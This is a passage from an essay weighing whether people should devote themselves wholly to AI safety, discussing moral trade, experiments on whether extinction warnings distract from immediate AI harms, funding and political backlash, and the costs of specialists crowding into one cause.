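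A group devoted to safety could make similar deals. If the last tenth of its effort adds only 1% to safety, it might spend that tenth helping doctors use AI in poor countries. In return, the doctors might support a law on AI testing that adds 3% to safety. The group would then achieve more safety than if it had spent all its effort on safety directly. Moral trade therefore gives a maximiser a reason to compromise when others have something useful to offer, but not a reason to stop maximising.

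Such deals depend on trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet when she isn't there and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Contracts and receipts can help with the first worry but not much with the second. 80,000 Hours' interviewer added that people might threaten to do harm just so others would pay them to stop.

Ord also points out that maximisers are especially hard to trust in a trade. If nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it would not damage their reputation, most theories that judge acts only by their results tell them to break it once the other side has done its part. The doctors would have reason to be wary of a group with an unconditional commitment to safety, because it would keep its word only as long as doing so served safety. People who think that promises bind them regardless make better trading partners, so they may achieve more safety than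 they would if they put it above their promises.

### Competing for attention

A person can worry about several problems at once while working full-time on only one. Wiblin acknowledges that most people cannot switch to working on AI risk, so he hopes to enlist the public in other ways. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few of them consider the issue extremely important. Wiblin believes that if they did, and politicians knew this, the public could have more influence than the AI companies.

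Critics have long argued that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

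Three treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

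The table shows the effects of the headlines about existential risk. The P-value in brackets measures how easily chance could produce such a result, and is adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
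| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more concerned about existential risk without consistently making them less concerned about immediate harms. In the third experiment, participants in every group rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones. The main exception was in the second experiment, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it may have been chance. The results make it less likely that reading about extinction stops ordinary people from caring about bias, but *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*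 goes too far in treating them as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

The experiments cannot show how funders or legislators behave. A participant can give both kinds of harm a rating of ten, but a foundation cannot spend the same $1 million on both, and a parliament has limited time for debate. Participants also answered after reading a handful of headlines, whereas officials may hear the same warnings for years.

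Evidence about institutions is thinner and mixed. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $110,000 a year. In August 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, it raised this to about $440,000. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions about risks were on subjects related to existential risk. We can't infer from either case what the foundation or the government would have done without the publicity.

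Someone who wants as much safety as possible may still not want extinction to take all the attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talking about present harms could build more support for AI regulation, though the resulting laws might protect jobs and do little about extinction.

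More attention can also create more opponents. Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (September 2026) reported that the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) mentions accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour. Because of these attacks, Karnofsky's idea that spreading a goal can harm it is more than a theoretical possibility. The attacks don't show, however, that the warnings were wrong or that quieter ones would have worked better.

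### What specialists assume about everyone else

A surgeon can spend a whole career on hearts because other doctors treat lungs and farmers grow food. Similarly, it is reasonable for someone to give all their effort to safety if other people look after other goods. 80,000 Hours said that its decision to focus on AI would leave other causes more neglected. It hoped that people would start new organisations to give career advice on biosecurity and nuclear security, and it named existing groups such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. If those groups do the work, little is lost. If they close or follow 80,000 Hours into AI, a student who wants to prevent nuclear war may find nobody to advise them.

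Too many specialists can also choose the same cause. In Karnofsky's example, the world spends $10 billion too little on global health, and a donor with $1 billion may put all of it towards closing the gap. If 20 such donors independently reason this way, they will spend $20 billion and overshoot by $10 billion. Each donor's decision would have been right if the others had not done the same. This becomes more likely as the case for a cause becomes more persuasive, so specialists have to keep checking what others are doing. Someone unconditionally committed to safety would keep working on it regardless of what others were doing.

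People who work on other causes need a reason to keep doing so. If a movement keeps telling its members that AI is the best cause, those who work on malaria may conclude that they have chosen second best. Lim's *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity* offers them a reply. Effective altruists say that their movement is open to many moral views and causes. Lim argues that they therefore cannot call people misguided for supporting charities that train guide dogs, because those people may simply have different values. This reply is less useful to a malaria researcher who wants to save as many lives as possible and so has to compare the two causes by their results.

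If safety research took all the AI talent, researchers who now use AI to design medicines or forecast floods would have to leave that work. Few independent experts would remain to notice if the safety researchers were all pursuing the wrong idea.
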